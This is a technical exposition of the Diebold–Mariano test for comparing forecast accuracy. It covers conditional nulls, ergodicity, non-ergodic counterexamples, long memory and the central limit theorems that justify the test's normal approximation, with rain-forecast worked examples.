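A confidence interval is more informative than just stating that a test did not reject. The 95 per cent interval for μ is d̄ ± 1.96 σ̂/√n. In the 100-day rain example, the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.076, so it excludes a lead of zero but includes both tiny and very large leads.

To show that two forecasters are nearly equal, the analyst has to state in advance how large a difference would matter and show that μ lies within that margin. This is usually done with two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5 per cent level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin. Suppose a difference of 0.01 in Brier score would matter, and d_t has the same standard deviation as in the rain example. Even if d̄ were exactly zero, the interval would fit inside the margin only after about 910 days, seven times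 as many as the one-sided test needs to detect B's lead of 0.04 with 80 per cent power.

### Equal on average, or equal every day?

Two forecasters can be equally good on average while each is predictably better on certain days. The null μ = 0 is *unconditional*, which means that it concerns only the average. The *conditional* null is that the expected difference is zero given what is known at each date. For forecasts one period ahead,

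E(d_t | G_{t−1}) = 0 for every t,

where G_{t−1} is the information available when the forecasters issue their forecasts for time t. If the conditional null holds, so does the unconditional one, because an average of zeros is zero. The reverse is not true.

Suppose that half of all days are windy, that everyone knows in advance which days those will be, and that B's signal works only on them. On calm days the signal is worthless and the chance of rain is 0.5, but B still forecasts 0.7 or 0.3. B's expected lead is 0.04 on windy days and −0.04 on calm ones. The average is zero, so the unconditional null is true and an ordinary DM test should reject at about its nominal rate. The conditional null is false because B's expected lead depends on the wind, which is known in advance.

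Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test of the conditional null. The analyst chooses a list h_t of q variables known before the outcome, such as indicators for windy and calm days. Under the conditional null, none of them should help to predict d_t, so the average of h_t d_t should be close to zero. *Elicitability and backtesting* writes the statistic for this type of test as

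W = n m′ Ω⁻¹ m,

where m is the average of h_t d_t and Ω is the average of h_t h_t′ d_t². For large n, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom if the null is true. Consider a record of 200 windy and 200 calm days in which the differences match their expected values. The DM statistic is zero. The windy days contribute 9.1 to W and the calm days 7.7, for a total of 16.8. The 5 per cent critical value is 5.99, so the conditional test rejects easily.

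Which test to use depends on the decision. Giacomini and White distinguish between asking which forecast was more accurate on average and asking which will be more accurate at some future date. In the example, following B on windy days and A on calm ones gives an expected Brier score of 0.23, while following either forecaster all the time gives 0.25. Brehmer recommends the unconditional test only for choosing a forecaster for an unspecified future date about which nothing is known.

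*Elicitability and backtesting* argues that a regulator who has to approve one model for every day may still prefer to compare average scores, because they can always rank two models, whereas a conditional test gives no clear preference if one model is better in some conditions and worse in others.

The distinction disappears if B has all of A's information and both forecasters are ideal. Given what B knows, B's expected score is then at least as good as A's on every occasion, so there are no expected losses to cancel the gains. If μ = 0, the conditional expected difference must therefore be zero as well. In the example, B's gains on windy days could cancel its losses on calm ones only because B misused the signal when it was calm.

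A one-sided null can be conditional too. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, distinguish a *strong* null, that A is at least as good as B at every date, from a *weak* null, that A is at least as good on average up to each date. Rejecting the strong null shows only that B was better at some date, which is unsurprising when the forecasters are unrelated. They consider the strong null more reasonable when one data scientist produces both sets of forecasts and uses more variables for one of them.

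Econometricians disagree about whether the two-sided conditional null can hold for forecasts from estimated models. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that it cannot if the models are re-estimated on a rolling window. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, gives an example in which it does hold but stresses how unlikely that is.

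### From a better score to better information

A rejection in B's favour is evidence that B has the better expected score. Concluding that B also had information A lacked requires a further assumption about A. If A is ideal, a positive μ means that B used information A lacked, because by Holzmann and Eulert's theorem no forecast based only on A's information can have a better expected score than A's. This holds even if B's own forecasts are not ideal and A knows things that B does not.

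Checking whether A is ideal is hard because the analyst seldom knows everything A could have used. The analyst can instead check a weaker property, which Lerch and colleagues call *auto-calibration*. It extends calibration from single probabilities to whole distributions. If A is auto-calibrated, no one can improve A's expected score by adjusting A's forecasts without using other information. So if B has a better expected score, B's forecasts must contain information that A's do not.

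That conclusion is about A's forecasts, and A may know much more than they reflect. Suppose A sees each day whether the chance is 0.9 or 0.1 but always forecasts 0.5, while B sees only a noisy signal of that chance and correctly forecasts 0.7 or 0.3 from it. A is auto-calibrated and B scores better by 0.04 on average, even though A has more information.

The table sets out what each result supports. Every row assumes a proper score and a test with approximately the right size.

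| Result | About these forecasts, under this score | About information | Further assumption needed for the information claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test rejects μ ≤ 0 | B has the better expected score | B's forecasts contain information that A's do not | A is auto-calibrated |
| Test rejects μ ≤ 0 | B has the better expected score | B used information that A did not have | A is ideal |
| Test rejects μ ≥ 0 | A has the better expected score | A used information that B did not have | B is ideal |
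| Neither test rejects | The data do not settle which expected score is better | No conclusion | None would be enough |
| Confidence interval lies within a small margin around zero | The expected scores are nearly equal | B's extra information adds little under this score | B has all of A's information, and both are ideal |

A two-sided rejection supports the same statements as a one-sided rejection in the direction of the observed lead. Without the further assumptions, the claims about information can be wrong even if the test's conclusion about the scores is correct. For example, forecaster A may have a useful signal but exaggerate it so much that A scores worse than forecaster B, who has no signal.

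Even the claims about scores can fail if they depend on events that rarely appear in the record. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies forecasts of intervals that the outcome should rarely leave. A narrower interval scores better as long as the outcome stays inside it, so if the outcome never falls outside, the narrower interval scores better every day, even if it is much too narrow. The paper proves that when a record is likely to contain few or no outcomes outside the intervals, any valid test has almost no power. The DM test nevertheless rejects with probability close to one, whichever interval is really better.

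Holzmann and Eulert show that when two forecasters issue ideal point forecasts and one has all the other's information plus some that changes the forecast, the probability that the one-sided test detects the extra information approaches one as the record grows. They note that the test extends to full distributions. The forecasts can depart slightly from the ideal, as long as the total effect on the scores over n occasions grows no faster than √n. If the extra information is useless, two exactly ideal forecasts are identical, so every d_t is zero and the test statistic is undefined (zero divided by zero).

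If the forecasts are far from ideal, the test can still have the right size as a test of equal expected scores, but a longer record may not help it detect information. In the example where B forecasts 0.9 or 0.1, B's exaggeration cancels the value of the signal, so a one-sided DM test would reject only about 5 per cent of the time, even over 10,000 days.

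## Why does the average score difference settle down?

In the rain example, B's expected lead is 0.04. The average lead over 100 independent days has a standard error of 0.018, so it could easily come out at 0.02 or 0.06. A longer record should bring the average closer to 0.04. The law of large numbers guarantees this for independent days. When score differences are dependent, as they often are, the guarantee comes from the ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931.

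### Birkhoff's theorem

The theorem applies to a series that is strictly stationary and *ergodic*. A series is strictly stationary if any run of consecutive days has the same joint distribution whenever it starts. A stationary series is ergodic if every statement about the whole infinite series whose truth does not depend on when the record begins has probability 0 or 1. An example is "in the long run it rains on more than 40 per cent of days", since deleting the first year of data cannot change whether it is true. The long-run frequency of rain in an ergodic series is therefore not random, even though which days are wet is.

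Let Z_1, Z_2, … be strictly stationary and ergodic, and let g be a function for which E|g(Z_1)| is finite. Then, with probability one,

(1/n) [g(Z_1) + … + g(Z_n)] → E g(Z_1) as n → ∞.

In a forecast comparison, Z_t consists of the two forecasts and the outcome, (A_t, B_t, Y_t). The score difference d_t is the same function of Z_t for every t, so if Z_t is stationary and ergodic, d_t is too. If E|d_t| is also finite, d̄ converges to μ with probability one. Holzmann and Eulert rely on the same kind of convergence for each forecaster's average score.

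The finite-mean condition always holds for the Brier score of a yes/no event, because d_t then lies between −1 and 1. It can fail for the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit.

The forecasts and outcomes must be *jointly* stationary and ergodic. Suppose B reads the rain signal from an instrument that an engineer wired either correctly or backwards, with equal probability, before the first day. Either way, B says 0.7 and 0.3 equally often in random order, and it rains on a random half of days. Each series is ergodic on its own, but B's average lead over A, who always says 0.5, converges to 0.04 if the wiring is correct and to −0.12 if it is backwards.

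### Which forecasting methods qualify?

Suppose the outcomes and all the data the forecasters use are jointly stationary and ergodic. The forecasts then qualify if each forecaster always applies the same formula to the latest data. For example, a forecaster might follow a rule, chosen before the record began, of saying 0.7 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one. A model that the forecaster re-estimates from a rolling window of constant length also qualifies, such as Holzmann and Eulert's model for the DAX, which uses a 500-day window. Its coefficients change daily, but they are always the same function of the latest 500 days of data.

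When a forecaster uses an expanding window, meaning all the data so far, the score differences only approach stationarity. Suppose it rains on half of all days, independently, and forecaster A always gives a probability of 0.5. Forecaster B does not know the frequency and forecasts the share of wet days observed so far. After m days that share has variance 0.25/m, so B's expected Brier score is worse than A's by 0.25/m. If B starts with 25 days of data, the expected deficit is 0.01 on the first scored day. The average deficit is 0.004 over the first 100 scored days and 0.0009 over the first 1,000, and it tends to zero. Diebold suggests that the non-stationarity from an expanding window may be small enough for the test to remain approximately valid.

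If B instead uses a rolling window of the latest 25 days, the expected deficit stays at 0.01 and d̄ converges to −0.01. The average then estimates the accuracy of forecasts made from 25 days of data, whereas with the expanding window its limit is the accuracy of a forecaster who has learned the true frequency.

### Two worlds

A series can be stationary without being ergodic if a random event before the record starts has a permanent effect on it. Suppose a single coin toss before the record starts decides which forecaster receives the rain signal every day, while the other always says 0.5. The mean of d_t is 0.04 if B receives the signal and −0.04 if A does. Averaged over the coin toss, the mean is zero, so the null hypothesis μ = 0 is true.

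This series is covariance stationary. Its mean is zero and its variance is 0.0352 on every day. Once the coin has landed, different days are independent, so the expected product of two days' differences is 0.04² for one outcome of the coin and (−0.04)² for the other. Both equal 0.0016, so the autocovariance is 0.0016 at every lag of one day or more. The series is also strictly stationary, because the distribution of the differences does not change over time under either outcome.

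This series is not ergodic, because the statement "B leads in the long run" has probability one half. The average d̄ converges to 0.04 or −0.04, not to μ. Under a more general version of Birkhoff's theorem, the average converges to the expected score difference given everything that stays fixed for the whole series, which here is the result of the toss.

Within each world, d_t has a standard deviation of 0.183, so the DM statistic's distance from zero grows roughly as 0.04√n/0.183. The table gives approximate rejection rates for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

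| Days | Expected z in the world where B has the signal | Probability of rejecting the true null |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 200 | 3.1 | 87% |
| 400 | 4.4 | 99% |

A standard error that allows for autocorrelation does not help, because the analyst has to estimate the autocovariances from deviations around d̄. In a long record d̄ is already close to 0.04 or −0.04, so the deviations look like independent noise. Diebold's checks for trends and breaks would not reveal the problem either. The analyst would need several records, each with its own coin toss, to discover it.

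Knowing the true variance of d̄ would not rescue the normal approximation. That variance is

Var(d̄) = 0.0016 + 0.0336/n,

so the standard error never falls below 0.04, and d̄ divided by it converges to 1 or −1. A test based on this ratio would almost never reject in a long record.

The ordinary test's rejection is a mistake if the analyst wants to know about μ, which averages over both outcomes of the coin toss. But given the outcome that occurred, one forecaster has the better expected score, and someone choosing between the two for tomorrow should follow the one in the lead. The same result would be a poor guide to what would happen after a new toss.

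The average does converge to zero if the worlds keep alternating. Diebold notes that a series with apparent breaks may still be covariance stationary if the breaks have a "stationary rhythm". Suppose the signal has a 1 per cent chance each day of passing from one forecaster to the other. The autocovariance at lag k is then 0.0016 × 0.98^k, which approaches zero as k grows, and the series is ergodic. Convergence is slow because the long-run variance is about 0.192, more than five times the variance of a single day's difference. Even over 10,000 days, the standard error of the average is 0.0044.

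### Is covariance stationarity enough?

The two-worlds series is covariance stationary, but its test statistic does not have a standard normal limit. This contradicts Diebold, who wrote in 2012 that the test "requires only that the loss differential be covariance stationary" and concluded that the statistic then has that limit.

In *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2020) makes the same point with a counterexample that uses an estimated model. The statistic diverges with probability one even though the null is true. McCracken used this to dispute both the 2015 version of Diebold's claim and a similar claim by Giacomini and White.

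McCracken worked through such a case in a 2019 working paper, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*. The outcomes are 0.2 plus independent standard normal noise. A always forecasts zero. B forecasts the average of the first 25 observations and never updates it. Under squared error, ignoring the mean adds 0.2² = 0.04 to A's expected loss, and estimation error adds 1/25 = 0.04 to B's, so their expected scores are equal.

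B's first 25 observations have the same role as the coin toss. If they average 0.2, B has no estimation error and leads by 0.04 from then on, but if they average 0.5, it trails by 0.05. The autocovariance of d_t is 0.0032 at every nonzero lag, and d̄ converges to a limit that depends on those 25 observations.

McCracken simulated 5,000 records of each length and compared this fixed window with a rolling one. For each window length, McCracken set the mean of the outcomes so that the null hypothesis was true. The table shows how often a two-sided 5 per cent test rejected the null hypothesis for forecasts one period ahead.

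| Forecasts scored | Fixed window of 25 | Fixed window of 175 | Rolling window of 25 | Rolling window of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| 75 | 24% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| 125 | 33% | 11% | 5% | 6% |
| 175 | 39% | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 34% | 3% | 3% |

With a fixed window, more data make the test worse. Estimating the model from 175 observations makes the permanent part of d_t smaller relative to the noise, which delays the false rejections but does not prevent them. A rolling window keeps the rejection rate much closer to 5 per cent because each observation eventually drops out of the estimate. However, it can introduce autocorrelation that lasts up to one period less than the window length, even for forecasts one period ahead.

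Giacomini and White thought that the fixed window was compatible with *mixing*, the property that events far apart in time are nearly independent. McCracken suspects that they misapplied a lemma, which states that if a series is mixing, so is any function of a fixed number of its consecutive values. But a forecast for day 1,000 from a model estimated on days 1 to 25 depends on values almost 1,000 days apart, and the gap grows with each later forecast.

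A fixed window does no harm if it gives neither forecaster a lasting lead. In another simulation, McCracken centred the later outcomes halfway between the two forecasts, so the expected difference was zero whatever the first observations had been. For forecasts one period ahead, the basic test then rejected in 5 to 7 per cent of records, whatever their length. The fixed window also causes less trouble if the analyst asks only about forecasts from the coefficients already estimated, because the lasting lead is then part of what the analyst wants to measure. The result would not show that the method of estimation is generally better.

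Earlier accounts of the test included a condition that excludes both counterexamples. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) states the normal limit for "a covariance stationary, short-memory series". The chapter notes that this part draws heavily on Diebold and Mariano's 1995 article, so the condition probably comes from there. *Lesson19*, a set of lecture slides on the test by Triacca, also requires short memory.

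*Short memory* usually means that the absolute values of the autocovariances have a finite sum. An autocovariance of 0.0016 at every lag does not meet this condition. If the condition holds, the variance of d̄ is at most a constant divided by n, so d̄ converges to μ even without ergodicity.

Read literally, though, finite sums are still not enough for normality. Suppose d_t is a pure wave,

d_t = cos(2π(Ut + V)),

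where U and V are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that stay the same for the whole record. The mean is zero, the variance is one half, and the autocovariance is exactly zero at every other lag. But the peaks and troughs cancel so well that the sum of the differences never exceeds a bound set by U, however long the record. The DM statistic calculated with the true long-run variance therefore converges to zero instead of following a normal distribution. McCracken's diagnosis covers this case too: differences far apart in time have to become nearly independent, and autocovariances alone cannot establish that they do.

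### How quickly does the average converge?

The ergodic theorem gives no rate of convergence, so two series can both satisfy it and still need records of very different lengths before d̄ is close to μ. It also does not give the distribution of d̄ around μ. The analyst needs that distribution to compute a p-value, and finding it requires a central limit theorem.

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory* (Kruse, Leschinski and Will, 2016) studies score differences whose autocovariances shrink too slowly to have a finite sum. At long lags k they are roughly proportional to k^(2r−1), where the memory parameter r lies between 0 and ½. The typical error of d̄ then shrinks in proportion to n^(r−½) instead of n^(−½). With short memory, halving the error takes four times as much data. With r = 0.25 it takes 16 times as much, and with r = 0.4 about 1,000 times.

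The DM statistic multiplies d̄ by √n, which is too much when the error in d̄ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Kruse and colleagues prove that the usual test then rejects a true null with probability tending to one. Unlike in the two-worlds example, d̄ can still converge to the correct value, zero, but the test's standard error shrinks faster than the actual error in d̄.

Long memory in the outcomes or forecasts can carry over to d_t. Kruse and colleagues work out when this happens for normally distributed series under squared error, assuming that no combination of the series cancels their long memory. If the forecasts are unbiased, d_t has r = 0.3 when the outcome and both forecasts have r = 0.4, and it has short memory when all three have r = 0.25 or less. If the forecasts are biased by different amounts and all three series have r = 0.4, d_t also has r = 0.4.

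Kruse and colleagues also tested forecasts of the volatility of the S&P 500 share index. In conventional tests, adding the volatility implied by option prices significantly improved the forecasts. When they allowed for long memory, that improvement was no longer significant in most cases. Treating sudden price jumps separately from ordinary price movements still significantly improved forecasts at short horizons.

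## Why is the test statistic approximately normal when scores are dependent?

When days are independent, d̄ is approximately normal around μ by the classical central limit theorem, provided there are many days and none dominates the sum. For score differences that are related over time, the dependence must fade quickly enough that distant parts of the record behave as if they were independent.

### The variance of an average

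Write γ(k) for the autocovariance of d_t at lag k, so that γ(0) is its variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms. Each of the n days pairs with itself once, and n − k pairs of days lie k days apart, each of which counts twice. Dividing the total by n gives

n Var(d̄) = γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) γ(k),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. At any fixed lag, the weight 1 − k/n approaches 1 as n grows. If the absolute autocovariances have a finite sum, the long lags contribute almost nothing, and the right-hand side tends to the long-run variance

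σ² = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + γ(2) + …].

In the rain example, d_t is 0.16 when B is on the right side of one half (a hit) and −0.24 when B is on the wrong side (a miss). Suppose B still hits on 70 per cent of days, but hits and misses come in runs. The chance of a hit is 0.85 after a hit and 0.35 after a miss. The hits and misses then form a two-state Markov chain, a series in which the next value depends on the past only through the current value. The hit rate stays at 0.7 because 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7. The autocorrelation of d_t is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5 at a lag of one day and 0.5^k at k days.

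Since 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, the long-run variance is 0.0336 × (1 + 2) = 0.1008, three times the variance of a single day's difference. The exact factor for a record of n days is very close to 3 − 4/n, or 2.96 at 100 days. Using the long-run variance raises the standard error over 100 days from 0.0183 to 0.0317, about what 33 independent days would give. The same average lead of 0.04 then gives a z of 1.26 instead of 2.18, and the two-sided p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.21.

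An analyst who overlooks the runs will often reject a true null. If B says 0.9 or 0.1 and is still right 70 per cent of the time, μ is zero. With the same runs, a two-sided 5 per cent test that uses only the variance of d_t would reject this true null in about 26 per cent of long records.

### When the dependence stops

Call a series *m-dependent* if everything up to day t is independent of everything after day t + m, for every t. An independent series is 0-dependent. Janson (2013), in *On degenerate sums of m-dependent variables*, states the classic theorem of Hoeffding and Robbins and of Diananda for such series. If d_t is strictly stationary and m-dependent with finite variance, then as n grows

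√n(d̄ − μ) → N(0, σ²) in distribution, with σ² = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + … + γ(m)].

If we cut the record into long blocks and drop m days between neighbouring blocks, the sums over the blocks are exactly independent, and the dropped days make up a negligible share of a long record.

The differences need not even be stationary. Janson (2021), in *A central limit theorem for m-dependent variables*, proves normality for m-dependent series whose distribution changes over time. Let X_t be d_t minus its own mean, and let s_n² be the variance of X_1 + … + X_n. Besides finite variances, the theorem needs only the Lindeberg condition, that for every ε > 0

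(1/s_n²) Σ E[X_t² 1{|X_t| > ε s_n}] → 0.

The condition rules out cases where a few huge differences account for a share of the variance that does not shrink to zero as n grows. Under the Brier score for a yes/no event, |X_t| is at most 2, so the condition holds if s_n grows without limit. Under the logarithmic score it can fail, because the penalty on a single day can be enormous.

Janson also allows m to grow with the length of the record, under a stricter version of the condition. For Brier score differences whose sum has a variance proportional to n, it is enough that m grows more slowly than √n. If the outcomes are independent and B estimates from a rolling window of the latest m outcomes, d_t is m-dependent. A 25-day window is short compared with √n when there are 10,000 scored days, since √n is then 100. With 1,000 scored days, √n is only about 32, so the theorem gives little reason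 to trust the normal approximation for a 500-day window.

The long-run variance can be zero even though d_t varies. Suppose

d_t = e_t − e_{t−1},

where the e_t are independent with variance v. Then γ(0) = 2v and γ(1) = −v, so σ² = 2v − 2v = 0. Almost everything in the sum cancels:

d_1 + … + d_n = e_n − e_0.

If e_t is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, this sum is 0.2, 0 or −0.2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, however long the record is, so it never becomes approximately normal. The theorem still holds, but its limit is a constant zero, which gives no critical values. A good estimate of σ would be close to zero, so the DM statistic would be the ratio of two numbers near zero. If the ordinary standard deviation were used instead, the statistic would shrink to zero and the test would never reject.

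Janson proves that a stationary m-dependent series with finite variance has σ² = 0 only if d_t − μ is the change from one day to the next in another stationary series. Every gain for B must then eventually cancel, which would be an odd coincidence in a forecast comparison. But an analyst can create such a series by accident, by mistakenly seeing a trend in d_t and replacing each value with its change from the day before.

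### When nobody can predict the difference

A *martingale difference* is a series whose conditional mean given the past is always zero. For forecasts one period ahead, this is the conditional null, E(d_t | G_{t−1}) = 0, where G_{t−1} now includes all earlier score differences. If d_t is also stationary and ergodic with a finite, non-zero variance v, then

√n d̄ → N(0, v) in distribution.

The long-run variance is just v because the autocovariances are zero. For any k of at least 1, d_{t−k} is already part of G_{t−1}, so

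E(d_t d_{t−k}) = E[d_{t−k} E(d_t | G_{t−1})] = 0.

The score differences can still depend on each other. For example, large differences may follow large ones, as they do in turbulent markets, as long as nobody can predict which forecaster the next difference will favour on average.

The proof uses a general central limit theorem for martingales, which Janson also uses for m-dependent series. Let Δ_t = d_t/√(nv). The theorem requires that the sum of the Δ_t² tends to 1, that the expected value of the largest Δ_t² is bounded, and that the largest |Δ_t| tends to zero in probability. The sum of the Δ_t² is the average of d_t² divided by v, which tends to 1 by the ergodic theorem. The expected value of the largest Δ_t² is at most that of the sum, which is 1. The probability that some |Δ_t| exceeds ε is at most n P(d_t² > ε²nv), which tends to zero because d_t has finite variance.

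This argument works only under the conditional null. If B has an advantage, its expected lead usually varies from day to day. With ideal forecasts, nested information and the Brier score, this expected lead is (A*_t − B*_t)², which may stay high for weeks in unsettled weather. Then d_t − μ is partly predictable and has nonzero autocovariances. The martingale theorem can therefore justify the critical value of a test, but in general it cannot justify a confidence interval for μ or a power calculation.

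### When the dependence fades

Many series are neither m-dependent nor unpredictable. For these, the usual condition is *strong mixing*, which Murray Rosenblatt introduced in 1956 to prove a central limit theorem. Let U be any event that depends only on the series up to day t, and V any event that depends only on day t + k and later. The mixing coefficient α(k) is the largest possible value of

|P(U and V) − P(U)P(V)|

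over all such events and all t (strictly, the supremum). The series is strongly mixing if α(k) tends to zero. As Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, notes, the coefficient always lies between 0, which means independence, and 1/4. It reaches 1/4 at every lag in the two-worlds example, because both the distant past and the distant future reveal how the coin landed. For the chain of hits and misses, α(k) = 0.21 × 0.5^k.

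Ildar Ibragimov published the standard theorem in 1962. Suppose that d_t is strictly stationary and strongly mixing, and that for some δ > 0

E|d_t|^(2+δ) is finite and Σ α(k)^(δ/(2+δ)) is finite.

Then the sum of the autocovariances converges absolutely, and if σ² > 0,

√n(d̄ − μ) → N(0, σ²) in distribution.

Brehmer uses this theorem to justify the DM test. The last step is to replace σ with an estimate σ̂. If σ̂ converges to σ in probability, Slutsky's theorem implies that √n(d̄ − μ)/σ̂ converges in distribution to a standard normal variable. When μ = 0, this ratio is the DM statistic.

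The heavier the tails of the score differences, the faster they must mix. If α(k) falls in proportion to k^(−a), the sum is finite when a > 1 + 2/δ.

| Finite moment of d_t | δ | Mixing rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order 2.5 | 0.5 | a > 5 |
| Order 3 | 1 | a > 3 |
| Order 4 | 2 | a > 2 |
| All orders, as under the Brier score | any | a > 1 |

*A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) still uses conditions of this kind. It assumes that the forecast errors have a finite moment of order 2p + δ for some δ > 0, where the loss grows with the p-th power of the error, and that they mix at a rate faster than 1 + 2/δ. For absolute error (p = 1), this implies Ibragimov's conditions on d_t. For squared error (p = 2), the errors have a finite moment of order 4 + δ, which guarantees only a moment of order 2 + δ/2 for d_t, so Ibragimov's theorem would need a rate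 above 1 + 4/δ. With δ = 1, the rate must exceed 5 instead of 3. An analyst who relies on the theorem should therefore check the moments of the score differences as well as those of the errors.

### From mixing to small autocovariances

Mixing is a condition on probabilities, whereas the variance of d̄ depends on covariances. An inequality connects them. Let X depend on the series up to day t and Y on the series from day t + k, and suppose that neither ever exceeds M in absolute value. For a given Y, the covariance is a linear function of X, so it is largest when X takes only its extreme values, M and −M. The same holds for Y. If X = M exactly when U happens and Y = M exactly when V happens, then

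Cov(X, Y) = 4M²[P(U and V) − P(U)P(V)].

So |Cov(X, Y)| ≤ 4M²α(k) for every such pair. In the Markov chain example, the autocovariance of d_t equals this bound. Subtracting the midpoint of the two possible values of d_t leaves 0.2 and −0.2, so M = 0.2 and the bound is 4 × 0.04 × 0.21 × 0.5^k = 0.0336 × 0.5^k.

Unbounded differences need one more step. Scale d_t so that E|d_t|^(2+δ) = 1, and split each value into the part up to M and the excess. The bounded parts contribute at most 4M²α(k) to the covariance, and the rest contributes at most a constant times M^(−δ). A higher M makes the first bound larger and the second smaller. The two are of the same order when M = α(k)^(−1/(2+δ)), which gives

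|γ(k)| ≤ C α(k)^(δ/(2+δ))

for some constant C. This is where the strange exponent in Ibragimov's theorem comes from. If the right-hand side has a finite sum over k, so do the absolute autocovariances.

### Big blocks and small blocks

Finite autocovariance sums determine the variance but do not guarantee that the distribution is normal. A standard proof of normality uses a method that Sergei Bernstein developed in the 1920s. It extends the block argument for m-dependent series to series whose dependence weakens as the lag grows but never disappears entirely.

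1. Cut the record into r big blocks of p days, with small blocks of q days between them. As n grows, let p and q grow too, but let q/p and p/n tend to zero.
2. Drop the small blocks. They contain about rq days, so the variance of their sum is at most rq times the sum of the absolute autocovariances at all lags, positive and negative. Relative to n this tends to zero, because rq/n is at most about q/p.
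3. Treat the big blocks as independent. The covariance inequality, applied to one block after another, shows that this changes the characteristic function of their sum by at most 16rα(q). (The characteristic function is the expected value of e^(iuS) for a sum S and a number u, and it determines the distribution of S.) The gaps must be long enough for rα(q) to tend to zero.
4. Apply the classical theorem to the r independent block sums. Each has a variance of about pσ², so together they have about nσ².

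For the Markov chain with 10,000 days, one could choose 100 big blocks of 80 days, with gaps of 20. The bound in step 3 would then be 16 × 100 × 0.21 × 0.5^20, or about 0.0003. The gaps would take up a fifth of the record, but that share shrinks in longer records. All the requirements hold in the limit if, for instance, p is near the cube root of n and q is near the square of log n. The block sums then also meet the Lindeberg condition, since a bounded difference summed over p days is small compared with √n. When mixing is slower, fewer choices of block and gap length work, and the proof requires finer bounds on the block sums.

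### Gordin's condition

Strong mixing restricts every event in the distant future, which is more than the test needs. In 1969 Mikhail Gordin proved a central limit theorem that depends only on how well the past predicts the series itself. Let Z_t = d_t − μ, and write ‖X‖ for the square root of E(X²). If Z_t is stationary and ergodic with finite variance, a sufficient condition of this type is that

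Σ ‖E(Z_0 | G_{−k})‖ is finite,

where k runs from 0 upwards. Each term is the typical size of the best prediction of Z_0 from information k days old. Holzmann and Eulert take the theorem in this form from Richard Durrett's textbook *Probability: Theory and Examples*.

In the Markov chain example, the best prediction of Z_0 from k days earlier is 0.5^k Z_{−k}. Its typical size is 0.183 × 0.5^k, and the sum over all k is about 0.37, so the condition holds. The proof is short enough to carry out in full for this example. Define

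D_t = 2Z_t − Z_{t−1}.

Given the past, the expected value of 2Z_t is Z_{t−1}, so D_t is a martingale difference. Adding up the D_t over the record gives

Z_1 + … + Z_n = D_1 + … + D_n + Z_0 − Z_n.

The two end terms do not grow with n, so they vanish after division by √n. The martingale theorem then implies that the sum of the Z_t, divided by √n, is approximately normal for large n. If v is the variance of Z_t, the variance of D_t is 4v + v − 4 × 0.5v = 3v, which is the long-run variance again.

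In general, D_t is the amount by which the news on day t changes the best prediction of the total of Z_t and all later values. Gordin's condition ensures that this total is finite. Janson's proof for m-dependent series uses the same construction, which is simpler there because the news on one day can affect predictions only for that day and the next m days.

### Are score differences from ideal h-step forecasts (h − 1)-dependent?

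The error of an ideal forecast of the mean h periods ahead has conditional mean zero given what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. The error is therefore uncorrelated with errors h or more periods before it, but it need not be independent of them. Lerch and colleagues credit Diebold and Mariano with the observation that the errors of ideal forecasts h periods ahead are at most (h − 1)-dependent, which is too strong if dependence has its usual meaning. This observation motivates estimating the long-run variance from the first h − 1 autocovariances alone.

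In Holzmann and Eulert's simulated share returns, for example, the ideal forecast of the next day's mean return is zero, so the error is the return itself. The returns are uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated because volatile days tend to cluster. With the simulation's parameters, the autocorrelation of the squared returns is 0.34 at a lag of one day and still 0.21 at 50 days. Similarly, Holzmann and Eulert show that under an ideal one-day-ahead forecast of value at risk, whether the return falls short of the forecast is independent from day to day. But the score also depends on the size of the shortfall, which is not independent.

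The dependence can carry over to d_t even if both forecasters are ideal and equally good. Suppose that half of all days are windy, that everyone knows the wind in advance, and that each day has a 90 per cent chance of being like the day before. A has a signal that works only on windy days, and B has one that works only on calm days. Each forecasts 0.7 or 0.3 when their signal works and 0.5 when it doesn't. These forecasts are ideal given each forecaster's information, the horizon is one day, and μ is zero. But A has an expected lead of 0.04 on every windy day and B has the same lead on every calm day, so γ(k) = 0.0016 × 0.8^k for k ≥ 1. The variance of d_t is 0.0352 and its long-run variance is 0.0480. If we followed the rule for h = 1 and left out the autocovariances, a two-sided 5 per cent test would reject the true null about 9 per cent of the time.

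The rule does work under the conditional null for horizon h,

E(d_t | G_{t−h}) = 0.

A difference from h or more periods earlier is part of G_{t−h}, so the autocovariances are zero from lag h onwards, even if the differences remain dependent. The terms of Gordin's sum are also zero from k = h onwards, so the sum is finite and the central limit theorem holds. Holzmann and Eulert prove their result this way, although in their nested setting σ² is zero under the null.

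Lerch and colleagues concede that (h − 1)-dependence may not hold in practice, but consider the shortened estimate a reasonable choice. The theorem that justifies the test and the autocovariances that belong in its standard error depend on the comparison.

| Comparison | Theorem | Autocovariances that σ² includes |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, conditional null true | Martingale | None |
| h steps ahead, conditional null true | Gordin | Lags 1 to h − 1 |
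| Fixed rules that use the latest m outcomes, outcomes independent | m-dependent | Lags 1 to m |
| Imperfect forecasts, or forecasts that are equal only on average | Ibragimov or Gordin | All lags |

Forecasts are usually imperfect. Holzmann and Eulert remark that this imperfection does not distort the test's size in long records if the outcomes and both sets of forecasts are stationary and a central limit theorem applies.

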